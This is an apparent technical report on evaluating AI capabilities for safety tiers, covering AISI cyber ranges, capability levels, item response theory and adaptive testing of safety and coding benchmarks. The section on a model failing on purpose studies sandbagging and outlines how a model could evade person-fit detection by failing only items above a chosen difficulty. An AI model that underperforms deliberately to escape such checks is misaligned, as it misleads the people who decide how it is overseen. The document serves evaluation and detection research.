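Models have moved up the levels quickly. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. The expert level has the fewest tasks. If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, a rate of 73% measured on eight tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

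The definitions of these labels can change. In December 2025, AISI described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience, whereas the July post gives one to three years. A policy that set a tier border at "apprentice level" would have changed in meaning between the two descriptions.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels, which suggests that the levels measure much the same ability.

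AISI also gives each task a human working time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, although the April version had failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks with 50 million. The model had improved in between, but the contrast suggests that the longest tasks are not the hardest, since a long task may be laborious without requiring ten years of knowledge.

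If AISI removes the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps strong models within the range that the existing tasks can measure, which makes models easier to compare. But a tier decision should depend on what a model can do without the limit, since a determined attacker could pay for more tokens.

### Irregular's capability levels

To compare a model's success rates with a tier border, an evaluator must first reduce them to a single level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to do this. The evaluator runs each task several times, scores every attempt as a pass or a failure, and plots the share of successful attempts at each difficulty level as a curve. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

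Suppose a model succeeds on 90%, 60%, 20% and 2% of attempts at levels 1 to 4. Its success rate falls to 10% between levels 3 and 4, at about level 3.6 if the evaluator joins the points with straight lines. The decimal place means little, because nobody has established that level 4 is as far above level 3 as level 3 is above level 2.

Irregular's 10% threshold is deliberately generous, because it credits a model with tasks that it can do only occasionally. Under the Rasch formula, a model has a 10% chance on tasks 2.2 logits above its ability. This generosity makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can often try again. But an attempt with a 10% chance of success provides only 0.09 units of information about the model's ability, compared with 0.25 at an even chance, so an evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many attempts for the same precision. If a level has ten tasks and a model has an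 independent 10% chance on each, it will fail all ten 35% of the time.

The method also assumes that success falls as difficulty rises, but Irregular's results don't always follow this pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty.

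| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 10%, both models are placed between Hard and Elite, although Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol only 34. With a threshold of 20%, Astra stays between Hard and Elite, and Sol falls below Easy. A threshold of 35% doesn't give Astra a unique level, because its curve falls below 35% after Easy, rises above it again at Hard and falls below it again before Elite.

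Chance may explain why Sol scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. But if the difficulty predictions were accurate, Sol should have done far better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones. Irregular planted no vulnerabilities in these systems, which makes the challenges realistic but their difficulty hard to predict.

Irregular's method is stronger in how it connects capabilities to risk, because it scores skills separately and so prevents strength in one from hiding weakness in another. A threat may require several capabilities, each at some minimum level, and more than one combination may be enough. A model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination. On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100% in network attack simulation, 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, and 52% in evasion. If a threat required at least 60% in all three, Astra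 would not meet the requirement, even though its overall average is 84%.

### When people and models disagree about difficulty

Expert judgement is a sound basis for tiers only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of difficulty on six public datasets of science, mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers collected existing results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch formula. To check the estimates, they tested Qwen3 models whose results were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

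They then correlated these difficulties with measures based on people, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most correlations were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in the mathematics dataset MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in MATH.

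None of the datasets concerns hacking, and the length of an answer is a poor substitute for a specialist's judgement. The closest comparison to AISI's levels is a three-point expert rating of school science questions in the ARC dataset. That rating had only a weak positive correlation with difficulty for models, but school science covers a narrow range of difficulty, which tends to lower correlations. AISI's tasks run from those a data analyst could manage to those needing a decade of specialist experience, so its top and bottom levels probably differ in difficulty for models. Neighbouring levels are more likely to overlap, as FrontierCyber's Medium and Hard groups seem to.

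A tier defined by expertise would be less distinct if task difficulty overlapped between levels. Suppose expert tasks are on average 2 logits harder for models than apprentice tasks, and difficulty within each level has a standard deviation of 2 logits. A randomly chosen expert task would then be easier for models than a randomly chosen apprentice task 24% of the time. To raise its success rate on expert tasks from 20% to 80%, a model would have to gain about 4.4 logits of ability, compared with 2.8 if those tasks were all equally hard.

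A model's first success at a level would then be weak evidence that it had reached that level, because the task it solved may have been unusually easy. In this example, the easiest of eight expert tasks would typically be nearly 3 logits below the expert average, and so easier for models than the average apprentice task.

Human labels are still useful, because a threat model depends partly on which people an attacker would no longer need. But a model that passes half the expert tasks may be passing those that happen to suit models, and it could still fail apprentice tasks that a real attack also requires. As with METR's hours, an evaluator could keep the labels to explain the tiers and use models' results to place the tasks on the scale. This would take little extra work, because the results of past tests already exist.

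### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts, to test whether a model can sustain a long operation. Narrow tasks don't test this. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, and triggering an alert carries no penalty.

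In April, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished in six of ten.

If AISI had recorded only completed attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, but counting steps shows differences between them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17. The leading US models averaged 28.5. Once the range exists, this extra detail is cheap to collect, since a run of Opus 4.6 with the full allowance of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85.

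The same assessment used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks and gives credit for milestones on the way to the most severe outcome. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 reached that outcome on any task, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. With milestones counted, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

CAISI combines such results on a scale inspired by item response theory. A 400-point increase on this scale means ten times the odds of success, so one logit is about 174 points. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider confidence interval than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

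A skilled model can still complete few steps if its token limit is too low. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. With a limit of 10 million, a model that can complete the attack with more tokens would receive only a partial score.

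### Two formulas for graded results

Item response theory has two standard ways to handle a task that a model can complete in part. In the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, each grade k has its own threshold bₖ, the ability at which a model has an even chance of reaching that grade or a higher one:

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The chance of ending at exactly grade k is the difference between two such probabilities:

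P(grade = k) = P(grade ≥ k) − P(grade ≥ k + 1)

The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, compares each grade with the one just below it:

ln(P(grade = k) / P(grade = k − 1)) = θ − δₖ

Here δₖ is the ability at which the two neighbouring grades are equally likely. For a single grade, this gives

P(grade = k) = exp(kθ − δ₁ − … − δₖ) / S

where S is the sum of the top line over all grades, counting grade 0 as 1.

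For example, suppose a task has three stages, with thresholds of 0, 2 and 6 logits, and a = 1. Model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 2. The table gives the chance of each result for one run.

| Stages completed | Graded response, A | Graded response, B | Partial credit, A | Partial credit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 47% | 46% |
| 2 | 12% | 48% | 6% | 46% |
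| 3 (whole task) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.9% |

The two formulas give different figures because their thresholds mean different things, but both distinguish A from B. Under the graded response model, if the runs are independent, A has a 98% chance of never completing the whole task in ten runs, and B has an 83% chance, so an evaluator who records only complete successes will probably record zero for both. But A completes an average of 0.6 stages per run, and B completes 1.4. Grading a run of B by stages provides about 16 times as much information about its ability as scoring the same run only on whether it completed the whole task.

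In the partial credit model, ability enters only through kθ, so AISI's average step count over several runs contains all the information about ability in the results. The average omits some of that information under the graded response model, because some steps separate AI models better than others.

### Steps that depend on one another

One objection to counting steps is that they happen in sequence, so a model that gets stuck at step 17 never attempts steps 18 to 32. If an evaluator entered the steps in a Rasch fit as 32 separate items, that run would count as 16 passes and 16 failures, although the model attempted only the first of the 16 steps counted as failures.

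The false precision would be much worse than with MLE-bench's three marks per competition. A single run on 32 independent Rasch items whose difficulty matches the model's ability would give a standard error of 0.35 logits. If results on the 32 steps have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for repeated runs shows that they carry only as much information as about 1.9 independent items, and the standard error is about 1.4 logits.

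AISI's averages suggest that the dependence is strong. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten runs in April, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much above Opus 4.6's 16. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and its other nine runs averaged about 15. This pattern would arise if the attack had a difficult stretch around the middle and a model that got through it could usually finish. In that case, completing the later steps shows little more than that the model got through that stretch.

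The remedy is to treat the whole range as one graded item with a score from 0 to 32. The fit then counts each run as one result, not 32, and doesn't treat steps the model never reached as separate failures. A dozen models are too few to estimate 32 thresholds, so an evaluator would do better to merge the steps into four or five milestones. Repeated runs on the same range would still be correlated. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges.

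A graded score also can't show what a model would have done past the point where it stopped. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so its skill with industrial systems wasn't tested. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

An evaluator could learn more by starting some runs partway through a range, with the earlier steps already done. Each section would then be a separate item, which a model could attempt even if it could not complete the previous one. The sections would not be fully independent because they would share a network, but experts would not have to build a new range for each. These runs could also show whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long operation. AISI notes that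 evaluators cannot tell which from step counts alone.

### A range solved on first use

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, had no planted route through the network. It took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

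Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range, while GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12. A setup error had given the Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the range may have been easier than its designers believed. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

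Partial credit might have shown how close Sol came. But without a planted route, an evaluator can't list the steps in advance, and would have to define milestones by how much of the network a model controls. At the top of the scale, both Astra models succeeded every time, but the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Grading each run by the smallest budget within which it succeeded would also separate models with the same completion rate, without a new range.

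## Safety benchmarks: adaptive tests calibrated on 192 models

An adaptive test needs a large item bank, and AISI has too few cyber ranges to build one. Researchers have mostly tried adaptive selection on ordinary benchmarks, which have thousands of short items that many models have already answered. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) brought the method to language models, and two groups applied it to safety benchmarks in 2026. Adaptive selection beats picking items at random, but by less than one would expect from the headline savings.

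### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models on six public benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training). As one model improved during training, the adaptive test moved from very easy items to hard ones.

The method, Fluid Benchmarking, changes both how an evaluator picks items and how she scores them. To separate the two effects, Hofmann and colleagues also scored randomly chosen items, once by raw accuracy and once by estimated ability. They measured the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much its score fluctuated between successive checkpoints. Lower is better for both measures.

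| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With ten items, more than half of the improvement in predicted rank comes from the scoring, which an evaluator can use without an adaptive test. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improves the ranks but still halves the fluctuation, which helps a developer who tests checkpoints during training tell whether a rise in the score is real.

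Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items. On a benchmark where other researchers had identified the items with wrong answer keys, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a mislabelled item, so its estimated discrimination is low and the test rarely picks it. FUSE's bank can't benefit from this because it gives every question the same discrimination.

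The method is weakest for models stronger than all 102 used in the calibration, and these matter most for a new tier. As with BRIDGE's unsolved challenges, the calibration can't rank items that none of the 102 models solved. A stronger model would soon reach these items, and the test could no longer select the right one to give next. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly with new results.

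Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, measured how well a calibration works for newer models. They calibrated science questions from the ARC dataset on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date. The increase is modest, but the average covers all the later models, most of which were probably no stronger than the best earlier models.

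Li and colleagues also changed the selection rule to pick at random among the five most informative items. This limits how often any one item appears, and each was used in fewer than 12% of tests. The small loss of information would be worth accepting for a bank of dangerous-capability items, because a test that always starts with the same item and follows a predictable path would overexpose its best items first.

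### Eight safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which they believe is the largest analysis of its kind for safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at AISI. The team collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. They dropped items that no model answered or on which all models had the same result, which left 5,067.

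Five of the benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard instead counts a pass when a model answers a harmless request that looks dangerous. Health-ORSC covers harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA covers truthfulness. A "pass" is whatever response the benchmark scores as correct, so a model with high ability on HarmBench refuses often.

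To test adaptive selection, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and predicted the full-benchmark scores of the remaining quarter. They repeated this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items of each size and used the same statistical procedure to convert the results to predicted full scores, so any difference in error comes from the choice of items.

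With ten items, adaptive selection had 18–34% less error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. It also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 97–99% lower cost. With 25 items, adaptive selection had 4–21% less error than random selection. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

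Most of the 97–99% saving comes from using only ten items, and ten random items would save just as much. A fairer measure of adaptive selection is how many random items would give the same error. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, an 18–34% reduction at ten items is equivalent to adding about 5 to 13 random items. On an average of all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones, and it took about 55 random items to match them. Beyond 100 items, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

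Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, paid about $100 to put 12,708 multiple-choice questions to 29 models, or roughly $3.40 per model. Running thirty short questions instead costs almost nothing, but saving 99% of $3.40 matters little to anyone deciding a tier. The savings could add up for a developer who tests every checkpoint.

A fixed short test, in which every model gets the same carefully chosen items, is simpler than an adaptive test and keeps some of the benefit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item fixed test of refusal strictness with a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random items. Suppose the cut score is 60% and a model would score 65% on the full set. If the errors are roughly normal, the fixed test would put the model on the wrong side about 14% of the time, compared with about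 21% for a random set. Neither is accurate enough for a decision on safeguards, but either could be used to identify models that need the full test.

How an evaluator combines benchmarks can matter more than how she selects items. OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench reward opposite behavior, so adding their scores cancels part of the signal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method gave.

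### Discriminations that shrink in a second sample

An adaptive test selects items with high estimated discrimination, so it is vulnerable to errors in calibration. Among thousands of items, some will separate the calibration models sharply by luck, and the test will select those items.

The usual maximum-likelihood fit makes the problem worse. Suppose five models have an ability of −1 and five have an ability of 1, and only the five stronger models correctly answer an item of difficulty 0. The probability of this result is 4% if the item's discrimination is 1, 28% if it is 2 and 93% if it is 5, and it approaches 100% as discrimination increases further. The fit therefore gives an infinite discrimination, although ten answers are too few to establish that the item separates models so sharply.

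Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevented this by regularising the fit, which means penalising implausible values. They used a log-normal prior, a starting assumption that discriminations are positive and that very large ones are rare. In the example above, a log-normal prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, would lower the estimate from infinity to about 2.5. With more models, the data would gradually outweigh the prior.

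To check the result, they split the models into two halves and calibrated the items on each. They then took the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, ordinary fit | Discrimination kept, regularised fit |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

If an item's real discrimination is 28% of its estimated value, it provides only about 8% of the expected information when its difficulty matches the model's ability. The true standard error of an adaptive test made of such items would be about 3.6 times the reported one. If the real discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the reported error is still about a third too small. An evaluator could correct for this by using half of the models to choose the items and the other half to estimate their discrimination.

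Even a much larger panel of models may not make the standard error reliable. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 models and, in their strictest version, stopped each test when the standard error fell to 0.1. If errors were normally distributed with that standard error, the short-test and full-bank ability estimates would differ by about 0.08 on average. The average difference was 0.064 on TruthfulQA but about 0.16 on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Li and colleagues used different estimation formulas for the short tests and the full bank, which may explain part of the gap. An evaluator making a tier decision should still check the stopping rule against full-bank results.

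Instead of estimating discriminations, one can fix them all at 1, as FUSE does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues decided against this because the fitted values varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a standard statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. But equal discriminations scored better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. They attributed this to the size of the penalty. With about 170 models, whether to estimate discriminations or fix them is debatable.

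### Why random selection catches up

In June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues published a similar comparison on six safety benchmarks. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated the items on the rest, and found how many adaptively chosen items were needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

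| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

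The method worked best on AIR-Bench, where six adaptively chosen items could replace the full 5,694. But at about 50 items, random selection performed as well as adaptive selection. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses them up early, and a growing random set soon includes some of them by chance.

On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did badly even with a quarter of the items. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 were left to calibrate 11,435 items, so many of the highest discrimination estimates were probably due to chance. The adaptive test may also have drawn too heavily on one part of the benchmark. A fixed test of the same length, with items drawn evenly from four difficulty bands, reached a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the adaptive test lacked variety, which random selection provides automatically.

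Spagliardi and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation of the discriminations by their mean as a simple check before building an adaptive test. A high ratio means that a few items provide most of the information, so there is more to gain from choosing items well. The ratio was 0.92 for AIR-Bench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. But SafetyBench had a ratio of 0.93 and gained nothing at large sizes, while SimpleSafetyTests gained a lot despite its low ratio. The check is also less reliable with few models, because calibration errors spread out the discriminations.

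On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage for adaptive selection with ten items, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none with 17. These results seem to disagree, but one study measured the error in the score and the other measured the order of the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also calibrated on about twice as many models. In both studies, random selection was at least competitive with adaptive selection well before 50 items.

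A rank correlation of 0.90 is also a looser standard than it sounds. If an evaluator ranked ten models correctly and then swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. Such errors hardly matter on a leaderboard, but they matter a great deal if a cut score separates a swapped pair.

Estimated ability can separate models that all score near 100%, but the differences may depend on only a few answers. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and Spagliardi and colleagues found that their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has given only one unsafe answer. Two more would lower its estimated ability by about 1.1 logits if the items are equally hard.

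### Predicting tasks outside the bank

These comparisons measure how well a short test reproduces the full benchmark result. That favours any large subset, because the short test's own items count towards the result it has to predict. A 50-item test, for example, contains 17% of HarmBench's 296 usable items. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to know whether a short test predicts results on tasks she hasn't run, which these comparisons don't measure.

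Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judged selection by this stricter standard in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. Their dataset, WILD, contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, which are categories such as organic chemistry or precalculus. They calibrated on 55 models, then used a few answers from each of the other ten to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items.

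The formula describes each model by a general ability and several narrower ones. Its predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 adaptively chosen items, and by less than 6 after 128. The extra items reduced the error by only about one point because most of the remaining error comes from differences between tasks that can't be predicted from answers on other tasks. This kind of prediction fails when a model is unusually good at one dangerous skill.

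WILD also shows that the number of items is a poor measure of cost. A puzzle about faulty tables costs about 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a multiple-choice question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's expected information by the number of tokens it was likely to use. A Rasch item that is 2 logits too easy for a model provides less than half the information of one matched to the model's ability, but if it uses a sixtieth as many tokens, it provides about 25 times as much information per token.

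With this rule, bringing the error below 7 points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens worked much worse, since many of them provide little information about ability. The rule should work well for dangerous-capability tasks, whose running costs vary at least as much. For tasks that need expert marking, an evaluator could also include the marking time in the denominator.

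### What does not carry over to dangerous capability

The items in all these studies are short, plentiful and already written. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model one attempt and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, while AISI allows 100 million tokens per run for its 32-step network attack. Krumdick and colleagues say that their items are mostly short tasks with clear answers, and that longer tasks may require abilities these items don't measure. These studies don't show whether adaptive selection is worthwhile when each task takes hours.

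An adaptive test saves effort by skipping items, so it helps less when the bank is small. Suppose a bank has 300 items spread evenly over 6 logits of difficulty. About 50 of them will be within half a logit of a given model's ability. If the bank has only 15 tasks, like OpenAI's Cyber Range, spread over the same range, two or three will be that close, and an evaluator will probably run all 15 anyway.

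Large panels are also unavailable, because only the newest models can do the hardest tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn in a forum post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), that future models will need their own calibration even if the panel is large.

The main limitation of these benchmarks for setting tiers is that they mostly measure refusal rather than skill. A model may know how to make a weapon but refuse to explain it, while another may agree to help but lack the knowledge. A high score on HarmBench therefore doesn't show that a model belongs in a low tier. These tests are better suited to checking a tier's safeguards, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests after a developer has fine-tuned it. Short tests are most useful for these checks because they need to be repeated often.

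The biology part of WMDP is the exception because it tests hazardous knowledge. Spagliardi and colleagues score a correct answer as unsafe, so their scale runs from most to least knowledgeable. Adaptive selection used 78 questions, 94% fewer than the full test, and reached a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for random selection. This advantage is small, so an evaluator with few models could reasonably use random questions to avoid the risk of a bad calibration.

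### When a model fails on purpose

Deliberate failures lead an adaptive test to select easier items. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 but fails half its items on purpose, at random. The test starts at difficulty 0, where an honest model of this ability would pass 95% of items. This model passes 48%, close to the 50% expected for an honest model with an ability of 0, so the test keeps selecting items near difficulty 0. After 30 Rasch items, the ability estimate is close to 0 with a standard error of about 0.37, and the test has included few of the hard items that could have revealed the model's skill.

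On a fixed test with a wide range of difficulty, the same behaviour leaves a trace. A model with an ability of 0 should pass about 95% of the items at difficulty −3, and this one would pass only half of them. Person-fit statistics look for such improbable patterns. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used starts from the log-likelihood of all the answers:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

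Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the chance of a pass at the model's estimated ability. The statistic then compares l with the values that an honest model of that ability would produce:

l_z = (l − mean of l) / (standard deviation of l)

For example, a test might have two easy items, two medium ones and two hard ones, which a model with an ability of 0 would pass 95%, 50% and 5% of the time. Under the Rasch formula, a model that passes any three of the six gets an ability estimate of 0, but the statistic depends on which three it passes.

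| Items passed | Ability estimate | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| Both easy, one medium | 0 | 0.46 |
| One easy, both medium | 0 | −1.84 |
| One medium, both hard | 0 | −8.72 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items. They told models in a prompt that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution, either on every item, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Extra caution raises a model's HarmBench score, but the same refusals would lower its score on a capability test. The statistic can flag an improbable pattern in either case. Their threshold of −0.87 flags 10% of models given no such instruction.

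| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| Trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Person-fit works when a model changes its behaviour on only some items, but a model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model a 40-item test and compared the resulting ability estimate with an earlier one. Caution on every item shifted the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, and the comparison flagged 84% of these runs. Together, person-fit and the comparison caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind.

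The rates come from small samples, with 10 or 11 runs for each combination of prompt and scope. If 2 of 50 models were cautious only in their weakest category, person-fit would flag about seven models, about five of them honest. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish intent, because a model trained on data without virology could fail virology questions in the same pattern as one that hides its knowledge.

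The ability check needs an earlier estimate for the same model, from a test on which it did not sandbag. Evaluators usually have to place newly trained models in tiers, and these have no earlier estimate. An evaluator could compare a new model with its predecessor, but a model that has improved by 2 logits and sandbags by 2 logits would show no change. Earlier checkpoints of the same model would give a better comparison, provided they did not sandbag.

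Person-fit statistics are less effective in adaptive tests. An item with a pass rate of 50% adds ln 0.5 to the log-likelihood whether the model passes or fails, so neither result makes the response pattern more or less probable. Because an adaptive test picks items near that rate, it removes the evidence of deliberate failure. Adding a few items that are far too easy for the model restores that evidence. An honest model with a 98% chance of passing each of five such items will pass all five about 90% of the time, while a model that fails half its items at random will do so only 3% of the time. If the added questions are short, they take almost no extra testing time.

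Stored answers can also show whether a developer has changed the model behind a service since its evaluation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 services a second time, on 500 items each, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. One service gave different results on 34% of TruthfulQA items after two months, compared with 2% expected from ordinary variation. An evaluator who reruns an old model to link two scales should check for such changes first, because an unannounced change to that model would shift every new difficulty estimate.

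None of these checks has been tested against a model that is good at hiding its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and they note that a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. Such a model could answer easy items honestly and deliberately fail every item above a chosen difficulty. Its answers would closely match those expected from a less able model, and it would also pass the extra easy items. The evaluator would need evidence from outside the test, such as signs of greater skill in the model's ordinary work.

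## Coding agents: adaptive testing when each task is long and costly

Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub problems, costs $350 to $500 on average, whereas skipping a short prompt saves only a fraction of a cent. Public coding benchmarks are also the closest stand-in for expert-built tests of dangerous capability. An agent works on each task in many steps, an automatic test checks the result, and leaderboards record which of dozens of agents passed. Four studies from 2026 used these records to reduce the number of tasks a new agent must run. All four report large savings, but there is least evidence for agents stronger than those already on the leaderboard.

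### A model and its scaffold

A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and controls how it works through a task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each part its own ability and add the two together:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θₘ + θₛ − b

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Separating the two abilities makes it easier to link leaderboards, which rarely have an agent in common but often share a model or scaffold. Ge and colleagues could therefore fit four benchmarks on one scale.

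The choice of scaffold can easily change a model's tier. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, list scores from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% with a scaffold called ForgeCode and 63% with one called Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimate ForgeCode's ability to be 1.3 logits above that of Terminus 2. If an evaluator tested a model with Terminus 2 and found it 1 logit below a tier border, the same model could be above the border with ForgeCode. METR's estimate of GPT-4o's time horizon also changed when METR used new testing software.

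The estimates for individual scaffolds are often poor. Of the 72 scaffolds in the joint fit, 46 appear only once, so the data cannot separate a good scaffold from a model that happened to suit it. There is also little evidence for adding the two abilities rather than combining them in some other way. Ge and colleagues predicted results on SWE-bench Verified almost as well when they used only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller. They also warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. For a tier decision, running the model with several strong scaffolds and using the highest result is safer.

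### Starting from an informed estimate

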